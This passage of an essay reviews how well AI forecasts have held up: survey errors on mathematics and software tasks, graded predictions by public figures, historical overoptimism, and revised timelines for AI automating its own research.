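The largest error was in mathematics, where a forecast of 30 years was 28 years too long. Even the most pessimistic quarter of the institute's experts had given AI a 30% chance of solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. The spring 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result already close to that, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

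Todd attributes some of his errors to the fact that progress on many tests is steadier in the odds of success than in the percentage, which probably explains some of other people's errors too. If a score starts at 2% and the odds double every six months, the scores are 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the first two scores expects a final score of 14%, a quarter of the true figure. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he based his forecast on a pace between the earlier one and the faster one.

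Forecasters underestimated some things, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on employment and GDP by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion looks too high.

Bold individual predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known ones. Five have been settled so far, and it counts only one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The predictions it marks as failed include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Amodei's prediction came true in 2026, at least at Anthropic, which fits Todd's rule about company leaders rather well.

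Over a longer period, AI researchers have made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. It also includes predictions by Good and Moravec. These were leaders of the field, and they were wrong by decades. The archive lists failed and open predictions but leaves out those that came true, so we can't tell from it how often AI forecasts fail.

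### The shortest and longest forecasts

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. The project's staff keep revising their dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Their August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little.

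Then METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

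Lifland and colleagues reach their dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods rely on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the old model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's figure. Those runs were very unlikely under the model, so this method relies on the model to predict the future even though it predicted the present poorly. Adding their estimate of the smaller speed-up in May makes the date later. They say they wrote quickly and may have made errors.

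Other forecasters still expect slow change. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that general AI is several decades away. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology slowly. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned readers not to treat disappointment with GPT-5 as support for this view. By the same reasoning, impressive results are weak evidence against it, since a model's ability to prove famous theorems has little bearing on how fast hospitals will change their procedures. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the loop described by Lifland and colleagues, which requires only a few AI companies to adopt the technology, and they already have.

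### Are the answers only gut feelings?

In June 2017, Dubhashi dismissed such surveys as collections of gut feelings. The 69-year gap between the answers to two versions of nearly the same question is good evidence for his view, because people with a considered estimate would not give answers that far apart.

But a forecast based on gut feeling can still be checked once its date arrives, and recent ones have mostly been too late. If forecasters never learned from their errors, that would be a reason to shift every current forecast earlier. Todd, however, had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Shifting a forecast that already accounts for this bias would make it too early.

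The recent record also contains fewer separate tests than it seems to. Forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all depended on whether the faster pace after 2024 would continue. It did, so nearly everyone who had predicted a slowdown was wrong on several forecasts for the same reason. Whether optimists rank first or last therefore depends on whether progress was fast or slow in the period tested. Simon and Minsky had as much inside knowledge in their day as company leaders have now, and their forecasts were still too optimistic.

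Accuracy on near-term predictions may not show which long-term view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's results about equally well, and the slight edge of those who expected it later was not statistically significant. Erdil and Lifland can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what follows from them. The dispute is about whether AI research speeds up or stalls once people stop doing most of it, and no forecaster has a track record on that.
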